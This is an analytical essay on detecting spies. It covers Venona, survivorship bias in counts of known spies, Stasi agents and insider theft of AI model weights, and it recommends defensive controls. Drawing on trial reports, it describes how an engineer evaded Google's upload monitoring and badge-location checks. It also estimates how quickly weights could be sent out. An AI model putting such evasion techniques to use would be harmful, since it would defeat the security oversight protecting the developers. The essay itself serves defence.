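*Venona* (Haynes and Klehr, 2017) names Fuchs, Greenglass and Theodore Hall as sources inside the Manhattan Project. In 1944, Hall was a 19-year-old physicist at Los Alamos when he first offered information to Soviet intelligence. The New York officers used his real name in a message before giving him a cover name, so he was much easier to identify than REST.

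FBI agents questioned Hall in Chicago in March 1951, and he denied spying. Gold could not testify against him because Hall had used other couriers. Hall's friend Saville Sax, who had helped him contact the Soviets, also admitted nothing. Prosecutors never charged either man. Hall moved to England and continued his scientific career. He came close to admitting the spying publicly in the 1990s, after the American government released the decrypts.

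| Person | Evidence prosecutors could use | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Klaus Fuchs | His confession | 14 years in prison |
| Harry Gold | His confession, and identification by Fuchs | 30 years in prison |
| David Greenglass | His confession, and Gold's account | 15 years in prison |
| Julius Rosenberg | Testimony from Greenglass and others | Executed |
| Theodore Hall | No confession or willing witness | Never charged |

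All five appeared in the decrypted messages. The difference in Hall's case was that nobody who knew about his spying would talk.

The decrypts would have been difficult to use in court even without the need for secrecy. In a 1956 memorandum, Alan Belmont, a senior FBI official, warned that a court might reject them as hearsay because the Soviet officers who wrote them could not testify. He also noted that many were fragmentary and that identifying the people behind cover names involved assumptions. Some of those identifications were wrong. A footnote in one translation identified a cover name as Greenglass when it stood for the newspaper columnist Walter Lippmann. Benson warns that a name in the traffic is not certain proof of a secret relationship, because some of the people named were public figures whose loyalty was never in doubt.

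Prosecutors could also lose a case when investigators had evidence besides the decrypts. The decrypts led the FBI to Judith Coplon, a Justice Department analyst. Agents tapped her telephones and arrested her in March 1949 as she met a Soviet official, with secret extracts in her handbag. Two juries convicted her. An appeal court thought she was plainly guilty but overturned one conviction because the agents had no arrest warrant and prosecutors had withheld records of the wiretaps. Another court ordered a further hearing on the wiretaps in the second case, and the government eventually dropped the charges.

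### Soviet agents inside the project

The KGB learned about Venona from its own spies. In 1945 Elizabeth Bentley, a former KGB courier, told the FBI that the KGB had heard something of the American effort in 1944. Bill Weisband, a Russian-speaking linguist at Arlington Hall, knew much more because he helped Gardner and others with their work. He had arrived without the usual security check in 1944, when the centre badly needed a Russian speaker.

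The decrypts exposed Weisband indirectly, by leading the FBI to Amadeo Sabatini, a KGB courier who admitted handling an aircraft worker named Jones York. In April 1950 York described an earlier handler called Bill, who had identified himself by producing the other half of a torn photograph of Shirley Temple. York recognised Weisband as Bill from a picture.

Weisband denied spying, and prosecutors never charged him with it. He served a year in prison for contempt after failing to return to a grand jury for more questioning. Arlington Hall had lost access to several Soviet military systems in 1948, and NSA blames him for very grave damage. But a Navy study that year found no clear evidence of a leak and described the Soviet changes as consistent with ordinary security measures.

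Kim Philby, a Soviet spy in British intelligence, was posted to Washington in 1949 and received summaries of the translations as part of his job. Investigators were then trying to identify HOMER, a wartime source in the British embassy who turned out to be the diplomat Donald Maclean. In May 1951, Maclean fled to the Soviet Union with Guy Burgess, another Soviet spy, before MI5 could question him.

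Even if the KGB warned an agent or changed its ciphers, it could not take back messages the Americans had already copied. The US Army had been collecting encrypted Soviet telegrams since 1939, years before it tried to read them. In 1940 it placed an officer at the telegraph company RCA, supposedly to study there, and he photographed foreign telegrams before they went out.

The project could also have ended before it found anything. Frank Rowlett, a senior codebreaker, recalled that in 1944 Carter Clarke of Army intelligence passed on a White House order to stop work on Soviet diplomatic messages, then told him to ignore it. No document confirms the story. In 1944 the team had not yet read any of the messages and did not know that any of them concerned espionage.

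Decryption still contributes to spy cases. The lead that started the FBI's search for Ana Montes, for example, reportedly came from Cuban communications. An agency can't plan on an adversary printing duplicate one-time pad pages again, but it can keep encrypted messages it can't yet read and pay people to continue studying them. NSA did this with messages from the 1940s until 1980, when many cover names were still unidentified.

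## What caught spies cannot tell us about uncaught ones

The Soviet sources whom the Venona codebreakers never identified are not on any list of convicted spies, so researchers cannot study how they avoided detection or whether a polygraph or a coworker ever nearly exposed them.

*Survivorship bias* is the mistake of judging a whole group by the members that some process has left visible. In studies of business, the visible members are usually the successes, because failed companies have closed. With spies it is mostly the failures who become visible. Four kinds of spy are missing from the record:

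| Who is missing | Example | Effect on a table of detection methods |
|---|---|---|
| Spies whom nobody ever suspects | Sources whose cover names remain unidentified | Leaves out the spies that every method missed |
| Spies whom investigators know about but prosecutors do not charge | Theodore Hall | Favours stings, which produce evidence for court, over decryption |
| Spies whose cases officials keep secret | Employees whom the CIA chose not to refer for investigation before 1976 | Leaves out whatever methods exposed them |
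| Spies whom investigators have not found yet | A careful person who began recently | Favours methods that work quickly over informants and old files |

Time eventually corrects the last of these gaps, but it may never correct the first.

Conviction counts can greatly misstate how many spies each method finds. Suppose stings, informants and decrypted messages each lead investigators to 20 spies. Prosecutors convict 18 of those caught in stings, because the stings were filmed, but only 10 of those named by informants and 2 of those found through decryption. A researcher counting convictions would credit stings with 60% of the cases and decryption with 7%, although each method found the same number of spies. These percentages would be the same if another 40 spies had escaped all three methods.

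### A conclusion that later arrests overturned

Taylor and Snow acknowledge that their list of 139 Americans leaves out undetected spies, but they still state that fewer than 0.001% of people with access to classified information ever commit treason. That figure can only be a rate for known cases. If the government had charged only one spy in five, the true rate would be five times as high.

They also concluded in 1997 that ideology had almost disappeared as a motive, since they knew of only six people who had started spying for ideological reasons since 1980. They quote William Webster, who told a reporter while director of the CIA that he knew of no traitor since 1986 with any motive beyond money. Both statements may have been accurate for the known cases. But Ana Montes, who spied for Cuba for ideological reasons, and Victor Manuel Rocha, another Cuban agent, were still undetected in 1997.

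If spies without unexplained money take longer to find, a list of recent arrests will always include too few of those who spy because of their beliefs.

### Are long spying careers becoming rarer?

According to Herbig, the share of known spies who spied for five years or more fell from 37% among those who began before 1980 to 18% among those who began in 1990 or later. The later figure may be lower partly because some long-term spies have not been discovered.

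Statisticians call a duration *censored* when observation stops before the activity does. Medical researchers face this problem when patients are still alive at the end of a study, but they know who those patients are. Undiscovered spies are missing from the data entirely, rather than recorded as unfinished cases.

Suppose there were two hypothetical groups of 100 spies, one early and one recent. In each group, five people start spying every year for 20 years. Two of the five spy for ten years and the other three for two years, and investigators find each of them as soon as they stop. The only difference is that data collection ends decades after the last person started for the early group, but in year 20 for the recent group.

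| | Early group | Recent group |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-year spies found | 40 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| Two-year spies found | 60 of 60 | 54 of 60 |
| Long careers as a share of known spies | 40% | 27% |

Anyone in the recent group who started a ten-year spying career after year 10 is still spying when the data end, so long careers seem to have become a third less common even though neither the spies nor the investigators have changed. If investigators took another five years to find each person after the spying stopped, the recent group's figure would fall to 20% (10 of 49).

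Herbig's own counts suggest that something similar may be happening in the real data. Her percentages include people whom the authorities intercepted before they had passed anything, and who therefore never had a spying career. Leaving them out gives a different pattern:

| Began spying | People who passed information | Spied for five years or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1947–1979 | 62 | 25 (40%) |
| 1980–1989 | 45 | 19 (42%) |
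| 1990–2015 | 48 | 12 (25%) |

Among people who passed secrets, long careers were as common in the 1980s as before. The earlier part of the decline in long careers came entirely from people being caught before they could pass any. Only the newest group of those who passed secrets seems to have had fewer long careers, and investigators have had the least time to uncover its members.

Twelve undiscovered long careers would bring the newest group back to 40% (24 of 60). That is not many, given that PERSEREC's count of people who began in the 1980s rose by 26 between its 1992 and 2017 reports, though a wider definition of spying may account for some of the increase. Herbig writes that there are undoubtedly more cases that nobody has uncovered or made public.

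Hidden spies are one of several possible explanations. The newest group contains more leakers, who are easier to detect. The collapse of the Soviet Union also removed the main buyer of American secrets, and agencies may have become better at catching spies. The published percentages cannot separate these causes, so they are weak evidence that spies now get caught sooner.

A fairer test would give every group the same amount of time to be discovered. Researchers could include only people who began spying at least 20 years before the data ends, and ignore any discovery that took more than 20 years. In the invented example, a ten-year limit is enough. Of the 50 people in the recent group who started in the first ten years, 20 had long careers, the same 40% as in the early group.

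### Cover names that nobody identified

A foreign service's own messages and files can reveal spies whom the authorities missed. By Haynes and Klehr's count, the Venona messages show that 349 citizens, immigrants and permanent residents of the United States had a covert relationship with Soviet intelligence. The Americans identified fewer than half of them, and nearly 200 remained known only by cover names. One of these, Source No. 19, had been senior enough to meet Churchill and Roosevelt privately at a wartime conference.

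Very few of the 349 faced trial. Haynes and Klehr name six people who were identified in the messages and charged, including Klaus Fuchs, who was tried in Britain. Their list omits at least Harry Gold and Ethel Rosenberg, but even 12 prosecutions would be only about 3% of the 349. Officials removed most of the others from government service or ended their access in other ways.

The secrecy also misled people who studied the subject. Haynes and Klehr write that by the 1980s many commentators, and perhaps most academic historians, had concluded that Soviet espionage in America had been minor. Those commentators and historians had a few trials, the word of defectors and a lot of circumstantial evidence, but they did not have the messages.

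Another source became available after the Cold War. Alexander Vassiliev, a former KGB officer, copied and summarised KGB files on its American operations from the early 1930s to the early 1950s. The Wilson Center's *Index and Concordance to Alexander Vassiliev's Notebooks and Soviet Cables* (2014) compares his notebooks with the Venona messages:

- Both sources give the same real name for nearly 200 cover names.
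- The notebooks identify more than 60 that Venona had left unidentified.
- Venona identifies nearly 30 that the notebooks do not.
- The notebooks correct four of Venona's identifications.

The four corrections suggest that the FBI and the codebreakers were usually right when they named someone. If these were the only errors among the names that both sources identify, the error rate was about 2%. The bigger problem was that they could not name many of the people, and more than half of the cover names in the index remain unidentified even with the notebooks.

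That does not mean that more than half of the spies remain unidentified, because cover names do not match people one to one. Julius Rosenberg had three at different times, and four people were called "Smith". Some cover names belonged to Soviet officers or to innocent public figures. The 60 new identifications must therefore have reduced the number of unknown Americans by fewer than 60. A person could also have a "covert relationship" without passing secrets.

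Other evidence suggests the count of 349 is too low. According to NSA, the KGB's most important sources outside high technology were in Washington. In 1945 its Washington office sent twice as many messages to Moscow as its New York office, but the codebreakers could read only 1.5% of the Washington messages. Any source who appeared only in the unread messages is missing from the count.

The unidentified people also differed from the identified ones. NSA reports that most of the unidentified cover names in the New York messages appear three times or fewer. Some probably belonged to minor contacts, but a valuable source's cover name would also appear rarely if most of the messages mentioning it were unreadable. Investigators had more clues about people the KGB discussed often, so the spies they could name were a poor sample of the whole network.

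### East Germany's agents in the West

East Germany should be an even better check, because the state that ran the agents ceased to exist. Its Ministry for State Security (the Stasi) spied on West Germany mainly through its foreign intelligence branch, the HV A. Herbstritt (2017), in *Inoffizielle Mitarbeiter von Stasi und Securitate in der Bundesrepublik*, estimates that about 12,000 West Germans and West Berliners worked secretly for the Stasi over 40 years, and that about 3,000 were still active in the late 1980s. Stasi-Mediathek, the Stasi archive's website, gives the same figures as minimums.

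These totals set only an upper limit on the share of agents West Germany had caught before 1989. If 3,000 of the 12,000 were still working, the authorities could have caught at most 75%. The true figure may be far lower, because many of the other 9,000 must have resigned, retired, died or stopped being useful. Even a successful counterintelligence operation could leave most of the network in place. TIME's *Mischa Meets His Match* describes one West German sweep that caught 81 key agents and many less important ones. If 3,000 people were working for the Stasi at the time, those 81 were less than 3% of them.

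The estimate of 12,000 covers a much wider group than insider spies. It includes petty criminals, people who watched particular addresses, and businessmen who smuggled technology. The share caught among people with access to government secrets could have been quite different from the share among the rest.

The HV A destroyed almost its entire archive, which makes a more exact answer nearly impossible. Müller-Enbergs writes in *Rosenholz* that it began shredding selected files in November 1989 and reportedly filled about 100 lorries. Some card indexes survived because the CIA obtained copies, known as the Rosenholz files. Parts of a database listing the agents' reports also survived.

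The cards contain far too many names to serve as a list of agents. The part kept with the Stasi files covers 133,000 West Germans and 24,000 West Berliners, according to Baltic Worlds (2012). Even if all 12,000 agents had a card, they would make up less than 8% of those 157,000 people. *Deutschland einig Spitzelland* (2011), Gedenkbibliothek's account of a talk by Müller-Enbergs, explains how an innocent person could end up in the index. East German border guards copied visitors' passports, and the Stasi used the details to make false papers for its couriers.

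Historians also fill the gaps with trial records, defectors' accounts and the known successes of West German counterintelligence. This makes the check partly circular, because some of the evidence about uncaught agents comes from caught ones. Müller-Enbergs said that beyond a certain point a historian's knowledge and skills are no longer enough, and further research depends mainly on intuition.

The prosecutions after reunification introduced a different bias. According to Herbstritt, West German authorities investigated about 3,000 of the agents in the 1990s and charged about 500. Most of those charged had worked until the late 1980s, because the statute of limitations protected people who had stopped long before. A study of the 500 would therefore include too many agents who spied until the end, while PERSEREC's newest group probably includes too few people with long careers. Herbstritt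 also reports that some agents served for more than 40 years, so at least a few spied for their whole working lives without West Germany stopping them.

### Estimating a hidden population from two lists

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them and putting them back, then catching a second batch and counting how many have marks. Researchers can do the same calculation with two lists of spies.

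Suppose that informants have named 60 spies and decrypted messages have identified 40, with 12 people on both lists. The informants had named 12 of the 40 people in the messages, or 30%. If they had also named 30% of all spies, then their 60 names are 30% of the total, which must be 200. If *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the lengths of the lists and *m* is the number of people on both, the formula is:

*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m* = 60 × 40 / 12 = 200

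The two lists contain 88 different people, so this estimate would leave 112 spies whom neither source had found.

The calculation works only if being on one list makes a person no more or less likely to be on the other. Spies rarely meet that condition, because the same mistakes can expose them in several ways. Suppose there are really 200 spies, half of them careless and half careful. Each list catches 50% of the careless ones and 10% of the careful ones:

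| | On the first list | On the second list | On both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 careless spies | 50 | 50 | 25 |
| 100 careful spies | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Total | 60 | 60 | 26 |

The formula gives 60 × 60 / 26, or about 138, which is 62 fewer than the true total of 200. If the careful spies never appeared on either list, it would give exactly 100, half the true total. Adding more careless spies to the lists would not help, because the lists would still contain no evidence of the careful ones.

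The Venona messages and Vassiliev's notebooks are a real example of lists that depend on each other. Using the Wilson Center's rounded figures, the notebooks identify about 260 of the cover names that appear in both sources and Venona about 230, with about 200 identified by both. The formula gives a total of 299, only nine more than the 290 that the two sources together identify. This is too low as an estimate for the whole Soviet network, because more than half of all the cover names in the index are unidentified. The two sources overlap so much because both draw on KGB records, and some passages in the notebooks are the full text of messages that the codebreakers had only partly read. Both therefore contain the most information about the people KGB officers wrote about most.

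Errors can also make the estimate too high. If three of the 12 people on both lists appeared under different cover names, a researcher might find only nine matches and put the total at 267 instead of 200. Arrests also raise the estimate. Once the FBI has caught someone through an informant, it has little reason to keep looking for that person in decrypted messages, so fewer people end up on both lists.

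Comparing two public databases, such as PERSEREC's and Taylor and Snow's, would not solve the problem. Both rely mainly on published accounts, so a spy whose case was never publicized would be missing from both. At best, the formula would estimate how many publicly reported cases the researchers had overlooked.

### What the record can support

A single well-documented case can show that a detection method can work, as the search of Ames's bank records did, or that it can fail, as his polygraphs did. The number of known spies is also a reliable minimum for the total, if the evidence against each is sound.

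The known cases cannot show what share of all spies any method catches, because they are consistent with very different arrest rates. If *Treason 101* is right that foreign sources account for about half of arrests, those sources expose about a quarter of all spies if the authorities arrest half of them, but only about 5% if the authorities arrest one in ten.

An agency that has found no spies may have none, or may be failing to detect them. To judge which is more likely, it must know how often its methods would catch a spy who was there. Employers can test some of their methods by staging incidents. If testers copy files in 50 planned exercises and security staff notice ten, the staff have caught 20% of a known total. The result holds only for the behaviour the testers imitated, and a real spy with years to plan may behave differently.

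## Detecting insiders who could steal AI model weights

Staged thefts would also be a good test for a company that builds AI models. Its most valuable possession may be its *model weights*, the learned numbers that make a trained model work. Anyone who copies the file containing them can run the model. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, took plans for the computers that train such models, not the weights, but his case shows how a large AI developer with extensive monitoring discovered a thief on its staff.

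### How Google found out about Linwei Ding

Ding joined Google in May 2019. According to The Wire China's detailed account of his trial, a recruiter began putting him in touch with Chinese companies in 2021. On 21 May 2022, he uploaded 129 files from his work laptop to his personal Google Drive. He first spoke to the chairman of Rongshu, a Beijing start-up, that month, and in June Rongshu offered to make him its chief technology officer. By December 2023 he had uploaded more than 14,000 pages.

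Ding copied text and screenshots from internal documents into the laptop's note-taking app, saved the notes as PDFs and uploaded them. A member of Google's security team testified that this removed details the monitoring software relied on, such as the authors' identifiers and the original folder. The software recorded about six million uploads and downloads a day, so Ding's 1,200 or so documents made up about one in three million of the recorded transfers over those 19 months. Nobody could have found them by looking at files one at a time. Counting transfers by person would have been more promising, because few employees can have sent 129 PDFs to a personal account in one day.

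Google also had a system that alerted security staff when an employee's door badge and computer appeared to be in different places, according to the US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024). Ding gave his badge to an intern, who scanned it at the office while he was in China raising money for his own start-up, Zhisuan. She testified that he had not told her the purpose of his trip and that colleagues often scanned badges for each other. His laptop's internet address should have revealed that he was not at the office, but The Wire China reports that Google failed to flag the mismatch.

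The monitoring did pick up one upload, on 2 December 2023, when Ding sent 66 files to a second personal account. Some contained information about Google employees, so the company suspected he might leave and poach colleagues. An investigator questioned him by video on 8 December, while Ding was in China. Ding denied that he was looking for another job and signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential files. The investigator closed the case.

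The investigator tested one theory mainly by asking the suspect, like the agent who asked Ana Montes about a single meeting. A search of Ding's earlier uploads would have revealed hundreds of confidential files and might have limited the damage. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer after he had signed the statement, less than two weeks before he resigned on 26 December.

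A tip from outside Google exposed Ding. On the night of 28 December, someone whose identity is still not public told the company that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as Zhisuan's chief executive. He had done so on 24 November at an event run by MiraclePlus, a Chinese start-up programme, which published an account of his pitch the next day, more than a month before the tip.

Google suspended his network access within an hour. Investigators then found the uploads in his logs, going back to May 2022, and camera footage showed the intern with his badge. But he still had his laptop. The next morning he entered the campus on a guest badge and deleted thousands of PDFs, which the logs also recorded, before Google locked the machine remotely.

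Google referred Ding's case to the FBI on 5 January 2024, and agents searched his home the next day. He had a one-way ticket to Beijing for 7 January, so he would probably have left if Google had made the referral two days later.

### The verdict and what remains of it

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. On 20 August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage counts because he found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit China's government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). Ding had applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai and hoped for state-owned customers, but the judge said this merely suggested an intent to "make money off the Chinese government" (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted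 of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026). Prosecutors offered no evidence that he had sent the documents to anyone, so as the case stands he is an insider but not a spy or a leaker.

On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to a day less than a year in prison and two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). The judge considered the standard range of zero to six months too low, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding*. Both sides have appealed. The government wants the espionage counts reinstated, according to the Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and Ding is challenging his remaining convictions, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned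 over US AI trade-secret theft*.

Jonathan Toebbe received more than 19 years for trying to sell Navy secrets. Ding's sentence is far shorter, partly because a company's files are not classified. Prosecutors in a trade secrets case also have to show that the owner took reasonable measures to protect the information. Ding's lawyers argued that more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the documents he copied, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). The jury still convicted him, but if a company gives very few people access to its weights, prosecutors will more easily prove that it protected them, and investigators will have fewer suspects.

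According to the FBI's 2018 complaint against Xiaolang Zhang, an engineer on Apple's self-driving car project, he returned from paternity leave, resigned and said he was joining a Chinese electric car company. His supervisor thought he was being evasive and called in the security team, which found a surge in his network activity and footage of him at Apple's offices during his leave. As with Ding, security staff found the evidence in the logs only after someone gave them a reason to look. Zhang pleaded guilty in 2022 to stealing trade secrets.

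Past employers may know things about a new hire that the current employer does not. Chenguang Gong, a Bay Area engineer, received nearly four years in prison for stealing a company's trade secrets. According to the US Department of Justice, prosecutors called his theft "the culmination of a long pattern" of stealing from American companies to benefit China's military. If they were right, a reference from an earlier employer might have been more useful than his last employer's logs, though companies are often reluctant to put suspicions about former staff in writing.

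### Why one day may be enough

Ding gathered his material over many months, and a defence expert witness doubted that anyone could rebuild Google's system from it. Someone who steals a model's weights has the finished model and needs only suitable chips to run it. Unless the company limited how much data could leave, the thief could send a one-terabyte file over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in a little over two hours.

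A navy can replace the keys that a spy like John Walker has sold, but an AI developer can't alter a stolen copy of its model's weights. That copy does lose commercial value over time. According to *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that pace continued, a rival could match a stolen model two years later with an eighth of the computing power that its developer used. But a model that can help someone build a weapon does not become less dangerous with age.

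If a secret buyer, such as a foreign laboratory, ran the stolen weights in private, the developer would also see no public sign of the theft, and the original file would still be in place. The first lead would have to come from the developer's own records, someone who knew the thief, or an intelligence agency that could see what the buyer had received.

The record of known spies gives a rough idea of how little time there might be. Among those who began between 1990 and 2015, about 49% were intercepted or spied for less than a year. Suppose this means that the authorities stopped 49% within a year, and that the chance of being stopped, *p*, was the same every day. The chance of lasting a whole year is then (1 − *p*)³⁶⁵, which must equal 51%:

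*p* = 1 − 0.51^(1/365) ≈ 0.0018

At that rate, an insider who copied the weights and delivered them within a day would have about a 0.2% chance of being caught first. If the theft took 30 days, the chance would be about 5%.

The figure is only illustrative. It is based only on spies who were eventually caught, so the true daily chance across all spies was probably lower. Many of the 49% were stopped while looking for a buyer, a step that an insider already working for a foreign service can skip. Excluding those intercepted before passing anything lowers the share to 29% within a year, or a daily chance of about 0.09%. The percentages are also based on how long people spied, not how long they went undetected.

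The least realistic assumption is probably that the risk of detection stays constant, and it is also the one a company can affect. Ding was no more likely to be caught on the day he uploaded 129 files than on any other day. If a company monitors every movement of its weights, a thief is most likely to be caught on the day of the theft.

### Which detection methods a company can use

| Method | Can an AI company use it? | Main limit |
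|---|---|---|
| Background checks | Yes, with consent and within employment law | They reveal little about what someone will do later |
| Polygraphs | Rarely | US law bars most private employers from using them for screening |
| Reports from coworkers | Yes | Staff must trust the people who receive them |
| Reports from relatives and outsiders | Yes | Callers need to know whom to contact |
| Checks for unexplained money | In part | A company can't demand bank records, and many thieves are unpaid |
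| Access logs | Yes | Someone must act on what they show |
| False-flag stings | With government help | Only investigators can safely pose as a foreign service |
| Informants in foreign services | Cannot rely on them | They may take decades to appear, if they ever do |
| Decrypted messages | Cannot rely on them | They depend on an adversary's mistakes |

Companies lose little by not using polygraphs, because polygraphs flag so many innocent people. Lacking access to employees' bank records matters more, though a company that discovers a theft can ask the FBI to obtain them. It should also ask about the employee's outside businesses and shares, because Ding expected to profit from owning a start-up, which would not have shown up as a suspicious deposit.

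Access logs are much better suited to protecting weights than to protecting ordinary secrets. An intelligence agency holds millions of documents and seldom knows in advance which one a spy will take, whereas an AI company knows which files matter most. Its staff also rarely need a full copy, because they can use a model through a controlled interface without accessing the weights. If authorised staff made ten full copies a week for legitimate reasons, a reviewer who spent 15 minutes on each could check them all in about 130 hours a year. The company would not need software to guess which copies were unusual, but it would also need logs that could reveal someone reading the file in small pieces.

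A company can add a decoy, such as a file that looks like the weights of an unreleased model but nobody has any reason to open. An attempt to copy it would justify an immediate inquiry but would not prove guilt, because automated backups and curious employees may open decoys too.

During its sting, the FBI left Nathan Laatsch in his job for weeks to gather proof. This approach is riskier with model weights than with paper documents, because a single mistake could give away everything. Before agreeing to a sting, a company should cut off the suspect's access to the real files without letting him notice, perhaps by substituting a decoy.

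### Where to start

The number of people who can copy the weights matters more than any method of watching them. If each person with access has a 1 in 10,000 chance of stealing them in a given year, a company with 1,000 such people has about a 10% chance of a theft that year, while one with 20 has a 0.2% chance. Nobody knows the real rate, but the comparison holds as long as the 20 are no more dishonest than the rest. The count should include system administrators, contractors and automated accounts. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that internal AI tools such as coding assistants may show users information they have no permission to see.

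The next step is to require a second person to approve any export of the weights. If one employee in 1,000 were willing to steal them and the company paired people at random, both people would be willing in about one pair in a million. Real pairs offer less protection because insiders can recruit or mislead people they know. Walker recruited a friend and two relatives, and the intern who scanned Ding's badge thought it was an ordinary favour. An approver who clicks "yes" to help a busy colleague adds no protection. The approver should come from another team, see where the copy is going and how large it is, and feel free to refuse.

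Logs should go immediately to a system that the weights' administrators cannot alter, so that a thief cannot delete them as Joshua Schulte did. When someone triggers an alert, investigators should review that person's past activity before accepting an explanation. They should also freeze the person's devices and account at the same time, which Google did not do.

Coworkers and outsiders need an easy way to report a concern. The intern had no reason to think Ding was a thief, but might have mentioned the favour if a rule had made scanning another person's badge a security matter and there had been a simple way to ask about it. A published address for outside tips would help detect someone like Ding, who advertised his Google experience to investors. When MiraclePlus asked for professional references, Ding supplied an email account in the name of a Google vice-president who had never met him.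 A message from MiraclePlus to the vice-president's work address would probably have ended the scheme.

Finally, a company should agree in advance with the FBI, or its equivalent elsewhere, on whom to call and what evidence to bring. Google took about eight days, over the New Year holiday, to go from the tip to a referral. That was just fast enough because Ding had booked a later flight, but an insider who has copied the weights to a drive might leave the same night.

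### RAND's security levels and the developers' promises

RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Nevo and colleagues, similarly recommends keeping all copies of the weights on a small number of monitored systems, reducing the number of people with access and setting up insider threat programmes. It also defines five security levels by the attackers each should stop. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues apply these levels to *algorithmic insights*, the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems. The last column lists some of the measures they add at each level.

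| Level | Attackers it should stop | Measures relevant to insiders |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs with a few days and up to $1,000 | Monitoring software on important devices |
| 2 | Skilled individuals with several weeks and up to $10,000 | Sharing research only with teams that need it; exit procedures |
| 3 | Criminal groups with up to $1 million, and insiders | Screening of new staff; monitoring for unusual behaviour; formal compartments |
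| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading state services, with up to $10 million | Two-person access; travel rules; searches on leaving secure areas |
| 5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states, with up to $1 billion | Government-cleared staff or an equivalent; no remote work |

Level 3 covers an insider such as a disgruntled researcher, who has good access but few resources. A board could easily misread it as also covering spies like most of those in this history, who had a foreign service to pay them, train them and tell them what to take. Stopping an employee with that kind of help belongs at level 4 or 5. RAND doubts that even level 4 would reliably detect an operative whom a state had placed in the company. Its main defence at that level is to ensure that no single employee can reach everything.

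Two-person approval for weights should come well before level 4. RAND's 2026 report places it at level 4 for insights, where it is a considerable burden because researchers use insights all day and often need to share them. Few people need to export a complete set of weights, so requiring a second approval adds almost no work. The report also suggests that a company might reasonably protect the two differently, aiming for level 4 on its weights and level 2 on its insights.

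That choice would leave the company exposed to someone like Ding, who took documents that were closer to insights than to weights. People can pass on an insight in a short conversation, and no log records what an employee remembers. RAND mainly recommends dividing the knowledge among compartments, but this slows researchers who need to combine ideas from several of them.

RAND based its security levels on expert judgment rather than data on thefts. The experts largely agreed about the basic measures and the danger from insiders, but they disagreed about expensive physical precautions. Most of those from intelligence agencies thought these precautions were essential, while some cybersecurity specialists thought they were poor value. Neither group could cite a case of stolen weights as evidence.

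Developers have promised narrower protection against insiders than RAND's upper security levels require. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it announced limits on outgoing data and two-person authorisation for access to weights. But the standard it was meeting did not require it to stop sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a state. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework used RAND's levels and recommended higher ones for more dangerous capabilities. Companies revise these policies often, so anyone relying on one should check whether the current version covers employees who already have access to the weights, since they are the most able to steal them.

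### Would clearances or a government project do better?

Government clearances would give AI companies screening and warnings they cannot get on their own. Investigators could check applicants against classified records, continuous vetting would report later arrests, and some agencies could require polygraphs. Officials could also share classified warnings with cleared staff.

RAND calls using cleared staff a more direct defence against planted operatives, but "still imperfect". Security clearances did not stop Aldrich Ames, Robert Hanssen, Toebbe or Laatsch from spying.

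Known spies are rare among people with clearances, so a long list of them doesn't prove that clearances fail. Of the 67 people in Herbig's study who began spying after 1989, about 37 held a current clearance, or between one and two a year. With roughly four million cleared people, that is about one known spy a year for every three million. This rate doesn't count the would-be spies whom clearances kept out. But the true number of spies is higher, by an unknown amount, and the people who guard a leading AI model would attract far more attention from foreign services than the average clearance holder.

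A government-run project would bring AI staff under the full set of controls and might get more help from intelligence agencies. But the Manhattan Project had guards, censors and security officers, and Klaus Fuchs, David Greenglass and Theodore Hall still passed its secrets to the Soviet Union. The CIA did not monitor individual users on the network from which Schulte copied its hacking tools. Moving the weights to a government building would not by itself fix that kind of gap in monitoring.

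The strongest argument for government involvement is that an intelligence agency may get the first lead. If an informant reports that a foreign laboratory is running a stolen model, the agency needs someone at the company it can tell. A few security officers would need clearances, and perhaps the 20 or so people who can copy the weights, but not every engineer. The company must also have kept its logs, since the report might arrive years after the theft. Clearing a small group costs much less than clearing the whole staff, which is another reason to cut the access list before clearing anyone.

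### The cost to employees

Security clearances normally require citizenship, so requiring one for everyone at an AI company would shut out many foreign researchers, and some would take their skills to a competitor abroad. Citizens may also refuse to work under the rules at the highest levels of RAND's framework, which include reviews of social media posts, reports on personal relationships, limits on travel and living quarters on site. A company that loses its best security engineers over such rules could become less secure.

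Monitoring reduces employees' privacy even when it catches nobody. One Google system records about three trillion data points a day on what employees do, which would be almost 19 million per person if 160,000 people produced them. Ding still went unnoticed. Closely monitoring the few systems that hold weights would intrude on fewer people and give investigators less to read. Employers should also keep these records away from managers who might use them to identify who complained to a regulator. RAND includes whistleblower protection at level 2. Staff who fear retaliation are also unlikely to report a colleague.

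Foreign-born employees also have reason to worry about unfair suspicion. In 2022 the Biden administration ended the China Initiative after a series of mostly failed prosecutions of academics of Chinese origin. Ding's judge said in April 2025 that he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved another country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. He let the case go ahead, and in June 2026 he rejected a claim that prosecutors had improperly kept people of Chinese descent off the jury. The evidence that Ding stole Google's files is strong whatever the prosecutors' motives, but colleagues with similar backgrounds could reasonably wonder whether they would get the benefit of the doubt.

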